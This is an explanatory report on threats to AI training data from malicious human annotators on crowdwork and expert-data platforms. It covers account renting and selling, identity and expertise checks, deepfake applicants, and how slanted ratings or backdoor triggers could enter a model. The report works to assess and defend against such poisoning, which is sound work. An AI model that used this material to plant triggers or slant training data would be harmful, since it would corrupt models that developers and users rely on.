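# Malicious annotators on crowdwork and expert-data platforms: how they could get in and how much data they could reach

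## How people's work reaches an AI model

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude first train them on very large collections of existing text, then on a much smaller body of material that people produce for training. Companies pay these people, called annotators, to write, rank, grade or review data used to train or test AI models. Developers often buy this data from data vendors, companies that recruit annotators and sell their work. Annotators commonly work from home on their own computers. Many never learn whose model they are helping to train, and the developer may know little about them beyond what the vendor passes on.

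An adversary could try to exploit that arrangement by getting people hired as annotators or by paying existing ones. Those annotators could then submit data meant to make a model worse at a subject, tilt its answers on a political question, or teach it to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Whether the attempt would succeed depends largely on staffing matters such as how vendors hire, who checks the work and how many other people do the same tasks.

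### From the client's order to the training set

The client, an AI developer buying data, tells a vendor what it wants. The vendor then sets up a project, which is a batch of tasks for that client with its own instructions and pool of annotators. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes one such project from leaked internal documents. OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT, then rate and criticise its replies, partly to make it less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree). Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

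According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, the data vendor Mercor organises the work of reading users' ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and brings people in through a recruiting firm, Crossing Hurdles. One annotator in North America earned more than $50 an hour. OpenAI presumably gets its information about that annotator through those two firms.

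*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a long Chinese-language feature in 凤凰网 that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes how a woman under the pseudonym Katya joined Mercor. She followed an advertisement from Crossing Hurdles to Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her about her résumé while her camera ran. A few weeks later Mercor offered her work, on condition that she sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined a chat channel where several hundred people were already working on the project. When that project ended, Mercor made her another offer and asked her to sign and to attend an onboarding call 45 minutes later, on a Sunday evening. Mercor could hardly have checked much that was new about her in that time, and presumably relied on the information it already held on her account. The person doing the work may also not be the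 one who passed the interview, because some account holders let another person work through their verified account for a share of the pay, a practice known as account renting.

On Project Lily, the annotator works on one conversation at a time, after OpenAI has run it through a filter meant to remove names, addresses and other identifying details. According to the summary of the documents in IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the annotator writes down what the user was trying to do, criticises several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rates them from one to seven. The instructions set out what to aim for, including fewer emojis and a more restrained tone, but the score depends on the annotator's judgement. Two honest people could easily differ by a point, so a dishonest rating could pass as an ordinary disagreement.

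A second person may then review the work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained instructions for contractors who review other contractors on OpenAI projects. These reviewers watch for annotators who secretly use AI. They are not allowed to use AI or AI-detection software themselves, and they must not tell an annotator what made them suspicious. Because the reviewers are also contractors, an assessor has to ask the same questions about them as about everyone else in the pool. A corrupt reviewer could approve or reject the work of many people. After review, the vendor delivers the items to the client, who can filter them again and mix them with other data before training.

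Most of this process is secret. Projects have code names, managers refer only to "the client", and contracts forbid annotators who guess the client's name from telling anyone, even colleagues. 凤凰网 found workers so worried about breaking these rules that they disguised even the code names in public forums, calling a project named Raven "Poe". This secrecy offers some protection, because it is harder to target a particular developer without knowing whose model a task will train. It protects some projects less than others, since an annotator who reads ChatGPT conversations all day can easily work out who the client is.

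### What annotators produce

The oldest type of data that annotators produce is the written demonstration, an example of what a good chatbot would say. On some projects, annotators also write a reasoning trace, explaining each step towards the ideal answer as a chatbot thinking aloud would, so that a model can learn from the steps as well as the result.

Annotators also make preference comparisons, judging which of two model answers is better. Ratings can serve the same purpose, since a reply rated six is preferred to one rated three. Developers commonly use large numbers of comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, it has a 73% chance of being preferred,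 and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's starting point. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Annotators never see most of the answers their choices influence. A consistent slant in enough of the comparisons could spread to those answers too, which is why the poisoning rate, the share of a dataset's items that an attacker has altered, matters so much.

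beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, which excerpts a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, recounts how grading by comparison produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception because a computer can automatically test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies therefore began paying professionals, billions of dollars in all, to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of the criteria that good work must meet.

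Some annotators write rubrics, others grade them, and others use them to mark a chatbot's answers or to write an ideal answer. Clients sometimes want rubrics only for problems that their model still fails, so annotators must also come up with such problems. In what Mercor calls "world-building", teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants spend days role-playing an office and produce a hundred or more documents for an imaginary business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A different team then uses the documents to try to make a model fail.

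These products differ in how much of a model's training one bad item can affect. A written demonstration is one of many examples the model imitates. A rubric can help decide the score of every answer the model attempts on a task, so one false criterion might do more damage than one false demonstration. But a rubric takes hours to write, and where other annotators grade it, somebody reads it closely.

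### Crowdwork, managed pools and expert platforms

Open crowdwork platforms let almost anyone register and take on small tasks. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* describe the site as a marketplace for tasks that need human intelligence, with thousands to choose from. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team hired thousands of people there to build ImageNet, an image collection that became central to computer vision, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of an earlier investigation by The Verge. Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the closing date for Mechanical Turk, after 21 years, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Other sites still let almost anyone register for this kind of work.

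In a managed pool, a fixed team works under human supervisors for a longer time. There is little public evidence on these pools. The news site bianet interviewed a man who spent two years on a project in a 30-person team at Yandex, the Russian search company. His project ended without warning, by email. Yandex pays experts less than its American rivals but has a reputation for stability and strong team leaders. A leader who has worked with the same 30 people for two years seems more likely than a stranger to notice if one of them started working differently, though one man's recollection cannot establish that.

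Expert-data platforms recruit people for their professional or academic knowledge. Examples include Mercor, Scale AI's Outlier and Surge AI's DataAnnotation. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor pays up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist and up to $150 for a poet, and gives a $250 bonus to anyone who brings in a new recruit. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Outlier has tested a feature that lets clients search for, screen and invite individual annotators, which would tell clients much more than they usually know about who is doing the work.

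Expert platforms select their workers, but the work itself can resemble crowdwork. A communications specialist told bianet that the workforce on her project tripled while she was there. Tasks disappeared within seconds, and she went from billing twenty hours a week to three hours in her final two weeks. Although she had passed the selection, she had no supervisor who knew her and no say in how much work she got. A planted worker could expect the same conditions.

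### How many people do this work

Headcounts for the industry measure different things, and vendors prefer the largest. Scale AI advertises "millions of experts", while the front page of its platform Outlier gives a smaller total (the page still contains placeholder text, so it may be a draft). The website AI Engineer reports an estimate for Surge AI by the company's chief executive, Edwin Chen. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale hosts, estimates earning opportunities across the United States and corrects for people who work on several platforms at once.

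| Organisation | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | "millions" | experts, in advertising | Scale AI |
| Scale AI | over 700,000 | people with degrees, by its own claim | beSpacific |
| Outlier | over 900,000 | "verified" experts | Outlier |
| Outlier | tens of thousands | people who earned money in one year | Outlier |
| Surge AI | over 1 million | contractors, estimate for 2025 | AI Engineer |
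| Mercor | about 30,000 | people at work in a given week | beSpacific |
| Mercor | over 30,000 | contractors hired during 2025 | Mint |
| OpenAI | over 10,000 | contractors on some projects | Cox |
| OpenAI | hundreds | contractors on Project Lily | Cox |
| All US platforms | 200,000 | earning opportunities in 2024 | Oxford Economics |

Registration totals are a poor guide to how many people are working. Outlier reports on its front page that it has paid out over $600 million to date. That is roughly $670 for each of its 900,000 experts, or a few days' pay at professional rates, so most of them must have done little or no work. The lower figure, tens of thousands of earners in a year, dates from when Alexandr Wang still ran Scale, so the ratio may have changed since. Adding the vendors' totals together would also count many people twice. Counts of active people, especially on a single project,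 are more useful to an assessor. Mercor's count may already be out of date, since its annualised revenue rose from $760 million to about $2 billion in the four months to June 2026, according to bianet.

### Four kinds of bad worker

A careless annotator guesses or rushes. An annotator who is dishonest for pay breaks the rules to earn more, for example by handing the work to a chatbot or inventing a qualification. A planted worker joins a platform on an adversary's behalf. A recruited worker is a genuine annotator whom an adversary later pays, pressures or persuades.

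Most of what journalists have documented is carelessness and cheating, but it shows which checks people can pass when they only want the money. A person with a hostile purpose could presumably get at least as far. On Mechanical Turk, according to The Next Web, a 2023 study found that up to 46% of workers were using AI to do their tasks. The Verge's earlier investigation found annotators who disguised their locations and kept several accounts in case a vendor suspended one. In the 凤凰网 feature, a retail specialist on an expert platform said she turned to chatbots after the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She had passed the vendor's selection, and the job included monitoring software.

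Vendors catch some workers who cheat by using AI. A contractor on OpenAI work told Cox that colleagues lose their jobs over AI use "all the time", and Mercor told him that it immediately removes from the project anyone it confirms has used AI. Nobody outside the vendors knows what fraction of cheats they catch. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, machine-like punctuation and very quick completion, which are signs of someone rushing. A planted worker has no need to rush, and one who wrote every word by hand while slightly skewing the ratings would show none of these signs.

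One of Cox's sources, who had worked on models for several AI companies, does not fit the scheme. This person sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training and at other times chose at random, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating as well. This is a single anonymous account, but if true, it describes a saboteur who was not working for an adversary. In practice, such a person resembles a recruited worker, since both have a real identity and real skills, and a check at hiring would find nothing wrong with either.

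An assessor must therefore answer five questions. Their order matters, because confirming that the account holder has a genuine doctorate doesn't help if somebody else is using the account.

1. Who is working? The vendor may have verified the account holder and still not know who is at the keyboard.
2. What do they know? An annotator without the claimed expertise can do harm with no bad intention, and false credentials are also a way onto projects that would otherwise be closed.
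3. Whom do they serve? A real expert under a real name may be taking instructions from someone else, and may have started to do so long after the vendor's checks.
4. What can they reach? This covers the projects open to the person, the kind of item they handle and the share of the dataset that they, or a group acting together, could supply.
5. Would anyone notice? The answer depends on whether other people see the same items, and on whether reviewers look for slanted judgement as well as for haste.

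## Checking that the account holder is the person working

An identity check matches a worker to documents, a face, a phone number, a location or tax details. Data vendors do most of this checking before an annotator's first task. It can show that a real person with a particular name applied for the account, but not that the same person does the work later.

### What each check establishes

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation of the trade in annotators' accounts, describes a typical sign-up. The applicant enters a name, address and phone number, confirms the number through a link, provides identification and tax details, and sets up payment, usually through PayPal. The account is then "ready to task". Vendors automate most of this because they want to hire quickly. According to DeleteMe's summary, Outlier's privacy policy also covers selfies, device and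 network data, and possibly biometric data, which the company can keep for up to two years.

A document check can show that a passport or licence looks genuine and, if the vendor can consult official records, that the details belong to a real person. It reveals little about who uploaded the picture. Dias (2026) points out in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that some people now sell photographs of their own identity documents as a paid data task, so even a genuine picture may have been passed between several people.

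A selfie ties the document to a face, but only at the moment someone takes it. A code sent to a phone proves that whoever holds that number took part in the sign-up. Tax details link the account's earnings to a taxpayer. This gives the named holder a reason to care what happens on the account, because a tax authority may expect them to report all of its income. Location and device data show where a connection appears to come from and whether the same computer has opened other accounts. A vendor can keep collecting this data after sign-up, so it is the most likely of the standard checks to reveal a change of worker.

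*Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*, an early 2020 post by Amazon Mechanical Turk, describes how Amazon combined such checks. Every worker in the United States completed a tax interview and provided official identification, which Amazon reviewed individually. Amazon used phone verification to help keep each account unique, and network and device data to check whether workers were where they claimed to be. It also ran periodic audits for false, re-used or cloned identities, and suspended inactive accounts so that nobody could take them over. Amazon planned to extend identity validation to all international workers that year, so some had presumably been working without it.

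The same post reports that investigators reviewed 99% of suspicious activity within 18 hours after it was flagged, though this figure covers only what Amazon had already detected. Amazon was also working with other companies to close websites where worker accounts were traded, so the trade in annotators' accounts predates the chatbot boom. Amazon immediately suspended anyone it found sharing an account.

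### Stolen, invented, bought and rented accounts

A stranger can end up behind an account in several ways, and a check that catches one may miss another. The stranger may use a stolen identity, without the real person's knowledge, or an invented one, which may include some real details. A real person may also pass the checks and then sell the login, or rent out the account and stay involved.

| Situation | The named holder | Most useful check at sign-up | Most useful check later |
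|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen identity | Knows nothing | Comparing a live face with a genuine document | Following up a victim's complaint, for example about unexpected tax |
| Invented identity | Does not exist | Comparing document and tax numbers with official records | Searching for faces or details that recur across accounts |
| Bought account | Has sold it and left | Few help, because the details are genuine | Another face check, or a look at changes of device, location or payee |
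| Rented account | Takes a share and stays in touch | Few help, because the details are genuine | An unannounced face check during work, or a look at changes of device and location |

Repeated face checks help most when an account has been bought or rented, because the vendor has the original holder's face on file and the new user's won't match it. These are also the cases journalists have documented best. The checks help least when the fraud began at sign-up. If an impostor passed the first check with a false document that carried their own photograph, every later comparison will be against the impostor's own face and will match.

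### AlgorithmWatch goes undercover

The AlgorithmWatch investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers began with a Facebook post that promised large weekly earnings from AI training work. The post linked to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. The man who ran the group had a Kenyan phone number and claimed to have verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines.

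The reporters joined as "Bartolome", who had a Spanish phone number, residency and identity document. Felix, who also had a Kenyan number, soon contacted him. Felix wanted someone in Spain to help set up an Outlier account that Felix could use or possibly sell. He was looking for a facilitator, a local accomplice who lends an identity, address, device or bank account to a hidden worker. North Korean IT workers have also used facilitators to get remote jobs under other people's names.

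Felix disguised his location and began the sign-up with Bartolome's details. A text message arrived on the Spanish phone, and Outlier asked for a photo ID. The reporters stopped there and broke off contact. They had shown that a man apparently in Kenya could get as far as the ID request, but they did not test the ID check or any later checks. Had Bartolome continued, he would have uploaded his own genuine ID, which the check would probably have accepted.

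Felix claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work, or 3,650 a year. That would be a noticeable share of the workers on Outlier, which says tens of thousands of people earned money on its platform in one year. He may have counted accounts that never received a task, or he may have exaggerated to impress a new partner.

The reporters then tried to buy an account. Rehan, another member with a Kenyan number, offered one that supposedly paid $35 an hour. He asked for $70, and once Bartolome had paid, he demanded another $30 for extra software. Bartolome paid that too, but Rehan then wanted a further $50. The reporters gave up, having spent $100 without getting an account. Another member of the group invited Bartolome to join a credit card fraud against a Spanish supermarket chain.

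Advertisements overstate how many working accounts are for sale, because some sellers are swindling buyers, who can hardly complain to the platform. An assessor who counts each offer on Facebook or WhatsApp as a compromised account will get far too high a number.

In their second experiment, the reporters switched roles. Posing as "Tudor", a Romanian, they advertised in a Facebook group for people to work on Outlier accounts for 40% of the earnings. Sanjib, from India, offered to sell access to an Indian account for $25, although few people wanted one because Indian accounts pay so little. Six others replied, all from Kenya, and all said they could get around the platform's location blocking.

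Victor said he had experience in maths, chemistry and biology and was already working through the account of a Canadian, who gave him 50%. He showed Tudor the account, which had no tasks in it that week. Jonathan, a mathematical problem-solver in Nairobi, said he had worked on an Italian account until its project disappeared, and sent images with dates and project names. Both men wanted work, so they had reason to exaggerate, and nobody checked their images independently. But someone looking for a job would have little reason to invent an account with no work in it, and annotators with legitimate accounts also describe work running out. The evidence from Victor and Jonathan for renting seems considerably stronger than Rehan's for selling.

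Mugo claimed to manage a team of workers for maths, physics, chemistry and general AI accounts, and to be a project lead at Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform. The second claim is unlikely because Remotasks had already left Kenya. But he had no accounts to offer. He told Tudor that Outlier had blocked 40 of them and that he could not work out why. If that is true, Outlier found a large group of connected accounts. It is unknown how long they had been working or how much of their data had already gone to clients. It also helps Outlier that Mugo didn't know what had given him away, because he could not correct it. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people and investigating the groups on Facebook.

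AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks, and whether hidden workers might give malicious actors access to sensitive material. Outlier did not answer directly, but said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" and fraud detection, and that it investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them where necessary. None of this conflicts with what the reporters found, because a person who rents out an account has already passed identity verification.

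### How large the trade is

Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes from a broader Business Insider investigation of the same trade, which found at least 100 Facebook groups that illicitly sold access to real and fake AI training accounts. After the reporters alerted Facebook's owner, Meta, it removed about 40 "groups and pieces of content" and said it was still investigating. Because that figure includes individual posts, Meta may have closed far fewer than 40 groups. Accounts described as verified remained on sale on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram.

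Internal documents that Business Insider obtained show that Scale AI, which owns Outlier, had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts and disguised locations for years. They are better evidence than the groups, because Scale can see its own accounts and has no reason to exaggerate fraud. But neither the documents nor the number of groups shows what share of the annotators on a given project are people the vendor doesn't know.

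In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, so it now owns part of a company whose accounts people trade on Meta's own social network. Meta could presumably do more than most vendors to find the sellers.

Other online work has had the same problem for longer. Fortune (2025) reported that the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that monitors technology companies, had found Facebook groups openly trading driver accounts for Uber, DoorDash and similar services. Someone who gets such an account avoids the background check its original owner passed. People rent accounts for many reasons, not all of them criminal. Specialists told AlgorithmWatch that families share a single account, that undocumented migrants borrow accounts from friends, sometimes for free, and that in parts of South America people hand over valuable accounts to settle debts.

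### Spam on Scale's work for Google

Weak identity checks also make it hard to keep a bad worker out. In 2025 the business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale programme to train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's summary of Inc.'s findings, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the programme was supposed to use specialists in relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 it filled up with what Scale called spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

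A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that there were "no background checks whatsoever". The manager recalled that the team assigning workers sent over 800 spammers at once, who spammed every task. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some spammers came back after Scale caught them by disguising their location. In those cases, Scale had evidently banned the account rather than the person. Checking new accounts for the same face or tax number might have stopped them, unless they were using somebody else's account.

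These are former workers' recollections, and Scale disputes them. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the article contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards that removed spam "before anything goes to customers". Inc. did not establish that the spam reached Google's models. In a passage that ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes, it only raised the question of whether unqualified workers had degraded Google's data. But even by Scale's account, it was relying on later filters to catch people it had already let in. Such filters may work well on gibberish, but they would be unlikely to remove a planted worker's careful answers.

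### Why people rent accounts

AlgorithmWatch explains that Outlier and its competitors recruit worldwide and pay according to what is usual in each country. The same person can therefore earn several times as much for the same work through an account registered in a richer country. Techsoma reports that DataAnnotation advertises a starting rate of $20 an hour for general AI work. If someone rented an account at that rate on the terms that AlgorithmWatch found, the renter would get $8 to $10 an hour and the account holder would keep $10 to $12. Dias puts average pay on data work platforms in Brazil below $2 an hour. That figure comes largely from simpler tasks, so the comparison is rough, but even half of an American wage could be worth taking.

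Many people also have no legal way to join these platforms. According to Techsoma, Outlier rejects Nigerian phone numbers at registration and DataAnnotation is closed to most Nigerian applicants. The journalist Jon Gold, citing a report by Rest of World, wrote in 2024 that Remotasks had shut down in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan and had blocked new sign-ups in several other countries, including Thailand. Scale attributed the shutdowns to "enhanced security protocols". The Bulba documents also include instructions to reject or remove contributors from Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

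Country bans appeal to a vendor overwhelmed by fraud because they quickly cut off whole groups of spammers, but Scale's bans probably also worsened its information about its remaining workforce. The ban in Kenya took accounts away from many experienced annotators, which is AlgorithmWatch's explanation for why so many of the people it met were Kenyan. Some of them kept working through other people's accounts. Scale would once have known such a person as a worker in Nairobi with their own record, but their work now appears to come from a Canadian or an Italian.

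The bans also make hostile workers harder to pick out. Suppose a vendor finds 500 accounts with signs of a hidden user, and one of those users works for an adversary. The other 499 are trying to earn a better wage, and all 500 seem to be disguising their location for the same reason. A location mismatch is therefore good evidence of rule-breaking but very weak evidence of sabotage. The vendor still has reason to act on all 500 accounts, because it cannot tell who any of these people are.

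### What a hostile buyer could get

None of these investigations found an adversary using rented accounts to tamper with training data. The buyers and workers they describe wanted wages, and several of the sellers wanted to steal from the buyers. The trade would still suit a hostile buyer. Rehan offered Bartolome an account for money, and AlgorithmWatch does not report that he asked what Bartolome wanted it for. His three demands came to $150 in total, a trivial amount for an organisation.

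A hostile renter could also outbid an ordinary one, who needs a share of the wages, because an adversary who cares only about the data could let the account holder keep everything. A vendor that hears of offers to account holders far above the usual 40% to 50% split should take them more seriously than ordinary advertisements.

People already buy other kinds of accounts for reasons beyond earning wages. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* identified Facebook groups, with over 531,000 members in total, where people traded verified accounts for buying advertisements. Sellers often offered these in bulk and for specific countries, including the United States, India and Brazil. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces and their later misuse. Scammers buy established accounts partly because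 the followers and past activity make them look trustworthy. An annotator's account with a long record of approved work could be valuable for a similar reason, since a vendor may trust its holder with better projects.

People like Mugo matter more to an assessor than a single renter does. An adversary could influence 40 accounts through one manager who already supplies the accounts and pays the team. The vendor would still see 40 separate annotators. If it gives several of them the same item and treats their agreement as a sign of quality, it could be counting one person's opinion more than once.

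The trade has drawbacks for such a buyer too. Accounts run out of work, as Victor's had, and platforms shut down others without warning. Mugo and Victor described accounts by subject or country, not by whose model the work would train, and a project's code name may hide the client from the person doing the tasks. A buyer could probably get an account for mathematics work with an American vendor, but it would be much harder to get one that reliably offers work on a chosen developer's model. Somebody with genuine qualifications might do better by applying under their own name.

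### One face check or several

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies identity before work begins and then monitors behaviour. Its statement does not mention further face comparisons. Mercor's on-camera interview would help later only if somebody compared a recording of it with the person doing the work. Some Outlier workers told Eastern Eye that the platform takes screenshots while they are on a task, and a source at Outlier said this was done to pay people accurately. Screenshots show the work on the screen, which can look the same when a hidden worker is doing it.

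A single check at sign-up makes stolen and invented identities harder to use, costs the vendor little, and has to be completed only once. But it does almost nothing against a bought or rented account. Repeating the check while the annotator works is more effective against these accounts. If a vendor checks a random fraction *p* of work sessions, the chance that an annotator faces at least one check in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With checks in 5% of sessions, someone who had bought an account would have a 64% chance of facing one within 20 sessions and a 95% chance within 60. On average, the first check would come at the twentieth session. The buyer could have submitted weeks of data by then, so the vendor would need to be able to trace and withdraw it.

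Account renting is harder to detect because the real holder is still cooperating. If the holder appears for four checks out of five, the chance of a failed check in 60 sessions drops from 95% to 45%. These figures are illustrative, since no vendor has published its own, but they show that the conditions of a check matter as much as its frequency. The holder can easily pass a check that comes with a day's notice or accepts a selfie from any phone, but has to be at the computer where the work is open to pass one that appears there without warning. A vendor can also check whenever an account changes device or payee, which would catch someone who has bought the account sooner than random checks would.

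Vendors could also compare each new applicant's face with those of all existing account holders to find people who run several accounts or return after a ban. This is much more prone to error than comparing one selfie with one document. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, an honest applicant to a platform with 900,000 registered faces, the number that Outlier advertises, would have about a 59% chance of matching at least one stranger. A vendor would have to either set a far stricter threshold, which would miss some real duplicates, or have people review the matches.

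Any repeated check also requires the vendor to keep each annotator's face on file, which some annotators object to on privacy grounds. If Outlier does delete biometric data after two years, it would have to enrol its longest-serving annotators again. Anyone who had taken over an account by then could enrol their own face unless Outlier checked it against the original identity document. According to DeleteMe, Outlier's policy lets it share the information it collects with its customers, the AI companies, so a client could ask when Outlier last checked each annotator's face and what happened to those who failed.

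Even with a check in every session, the account holder could sit at the computer, pass each check, and type in answers supplied by someone the vendor doesn't know.

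## Checking claimed expertise

A vendor may know who an annotator is without knowing whether that person is a cardiologist, so expert-data platforms also try to check what applicants know. An applicant can deceive a platform by inventing a degree, applying under a real expert's name, sending a better-qualified stand-in to the interview, or using AI to answer a test.

Some kinds of expertise are much easier to confirm than others. According to 凤凰网, Surge AI advertises lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court, while a recent job advertisement sought an expert in the humour of North American teenagers. A vendor can look up a lawyer, but no institution certifies expertise in teenage humour, so the vendor can only judge how well the applicant does the work.

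| Check | What it measures | False claims that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| CV | Whether the claimed history suits the project | Any of them, until somebody confirms the details |
| Interview by an AI system | Fluent, relevant answers at one moment | A stand-in, or live help from a chatbot |
| Domain test | Correct answers to set problems | AI help, or a skilled person with an invented degree |
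| References | Whether other people will vouch for the applicant | An invented career with invented referees |
| Degree or licence check | Whether someone of that name holds the qualification | A real expert's borrowed name |
| Trial task | The quality of a few finished pieces of work | AI help, or work by somebody else |

A CV alone is now very weak evidence. *‘Anthony from Staten Island’ said he developed a chat tool for Meta* (Gerut, 2025) describes an applicant to an identity-verification company whose entire identity was fake. In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Losowsky (2026) describes having to sort through what felt like a huge number of AI-generated applications after the newsrooms The Markup and CalMatters advertised for an engineer.

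### Interviews by an AI system

Mercor's AI interviewer asks questions about the role for about 20 minutes, transcribes the answers and evaluates them. Mercor calls this "the standard and only method for screening candidates", although its guidance also describes assessments and paid work trials. Applicants can practise as often as they like and retake the official interview up to three times, and hiring managers can see how many retakes they used. Mercor reuses the result for every application that needs the same interview, so an applicant who had someone else pass it for them once could get into several projects.

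The software also analyses speech. According to bianet, software of this kind uses pace, enunciation and filler words to judge how logically a candidate thinks. This seems a poor way to tell a real expert from a confident impostor, and it may count against experts who are nervous or working in a second language. On Reddit, bianet found people with doctorates who had failed to get a contract and could see no pattern in who got one. These applicants are unlikely to be neutral, but Mercor's guidance gives no error rate against which to check their accounts.

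Jakub Konečný, who runs the recruitment firm Titans, says in CzechCrunch's *Falešných AI profilů v náboru do firem přibývá* that people with minimal experience can now pass as senior IT experts in interviews because AI suggests answers in real time. He gives no figures. Screen sharing makes this help easier to notice, but Mint reports that Mercor requires it of only a small percentage of applicants.

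Employers have also met impostors in live video interviews. In IT Brew's *So you hired a deepfake. Now what?*, Harrison Tang of the data broker Spokeo recalls interviewing a man with a moustache. The person who turned up for orientation had none, and Spokeo fired him within hours. Tang noticed because he had seen both people, but on a large platform there may be no employee who sees both. Mercor could still catch such a swap by comparing the recordings it keeps of official interviews with the new selfie video that, according to its *ID Verification*, annotators usually record for each offer.

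IT Brew's *An AI security company’s tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026) describes how Jason Rebholz, who runs the AI security company Evoke Security, interviewed a job candidate who used a deepfake, a video in which AI alters or replaces a person's face. A stranger on LinkedIn had recommended the candidate and then pressed Rebholz to reply quickly. The candidate took 30 to 45 seconds to turn on his camera, his face looked oddly soft, and he laughed when Rebholz asked him to go through his career. Rebholz was already suspicious and knew what a deepfake looks like. An AI interviewer that scores only the answers would probably have missed most of these signs. Hoffman (2026) reports in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* that expert networks, which sell investors conversations with specialists, are now adding identity checks and questions meant to trip up AI avatars.

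Human reviewers can also notice patterns across interviews that no single interview would reveal. In Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, a former Mercor employee described watching a recording of a candidate who was supposedly at home but sat in what looked like an office full of people with identical headsets. The same room then appeared behind another candidate, from a different angle.

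Somebody detected the fraud in all of these cases, so the cases can't show how many impostors get through. A Hypr survey of 500 American human resources staff, which IT Brew also cites, gives some idea. Employers discovered about 42% of the hiring fraud they knew about only after the person had started work. Hypr sells identity verification and benefits from alarming figures, but even a much lower number would mean that interviews often fail to catch impostors.

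### Why false claims collect in expert pools

Researchers who run paid studies online have a similar problem, since a study open only to software engineers gives other people a reason to say they are engineers. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) bases its advice on experience with three studies that recruited through Prolific, a platform that supplies participants to researchers and AI developers. It recommends screening people in small, controlled batches, asking practical questions about technical skills and basic concepts, and using AI detection on the answers. It also notes that earlier attempts to recruit qualified engineers online had mixed results.

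When real experts are rare, impostors can outnumber them even if few members lie. Suppose a platform has 10,000 members, of whom 300 are software engineers, and 5% of the other 9,700 claim to be engineers because the work pays better. The platform then has 300 true claims and 485 false ones, so 62% of its apparent engineers are not engineers.

A test that passes 90% of the real engineers and 10% of the impostors would pass 270 engineers and about 49 impostors, so only 15% of those who passed would be impostors. If a chatbot helps 60% of the impostors pass, 291 of them would pass, outnumbering the real engineers. A second test would help little if the same chatbot could answer it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a vendor needs to measure how often non-experts pass with current AI tools, since a test that worked well in 2023 may no longer work even if its questions haven't changed.

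Trial tasks resemble the real work, but applicants do them on their own computers, and the vendor sees only the result unless it watches the screen or asks about the work afterwards.

### References, degrees and licences

Fatima Zaidi, founder of the podcast software company CoHost, says in *We almost hired an AI candidate. Here's what saved us* that she nearly hired a man who did not exist. Her team interviewed him seven times over two months and liked him. His referees replied instantly from Gmail addresses and said they were between jobs. On a video call, one of them moved and spoke almost exactly like the candidate. The candidate refused to provide human resources contacts at his former employers, and his LinkedIn profile disappeared within half an hour of the rejection email.

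The seven interviews had not exposed him, but Zaidi's insistence on contacts he had not chosen himself did. A data vendor that hires thousands of people a month is unlikely to put that much effort into each of them. Mercor lets annotators endorse their teammates, which takes less effort and may help judge skill, but planted workers on the same project could endorse one another.

A reputation can also grow from a claim that nobody checked. *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025) reports that one of the UK's most widely quoted psychologists did not exist. A public relations worker had been answering journalists' questions in her name, and each publication that quoted her presumably made her look more credible to the next. In *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026), staff at Qwoted, a site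 that connects experts with journalists, say the easiest fakes to spot are those who suddenly comment on subjects far outside their field. Data vendors could likewise look for people who claim several unrelated specialities.

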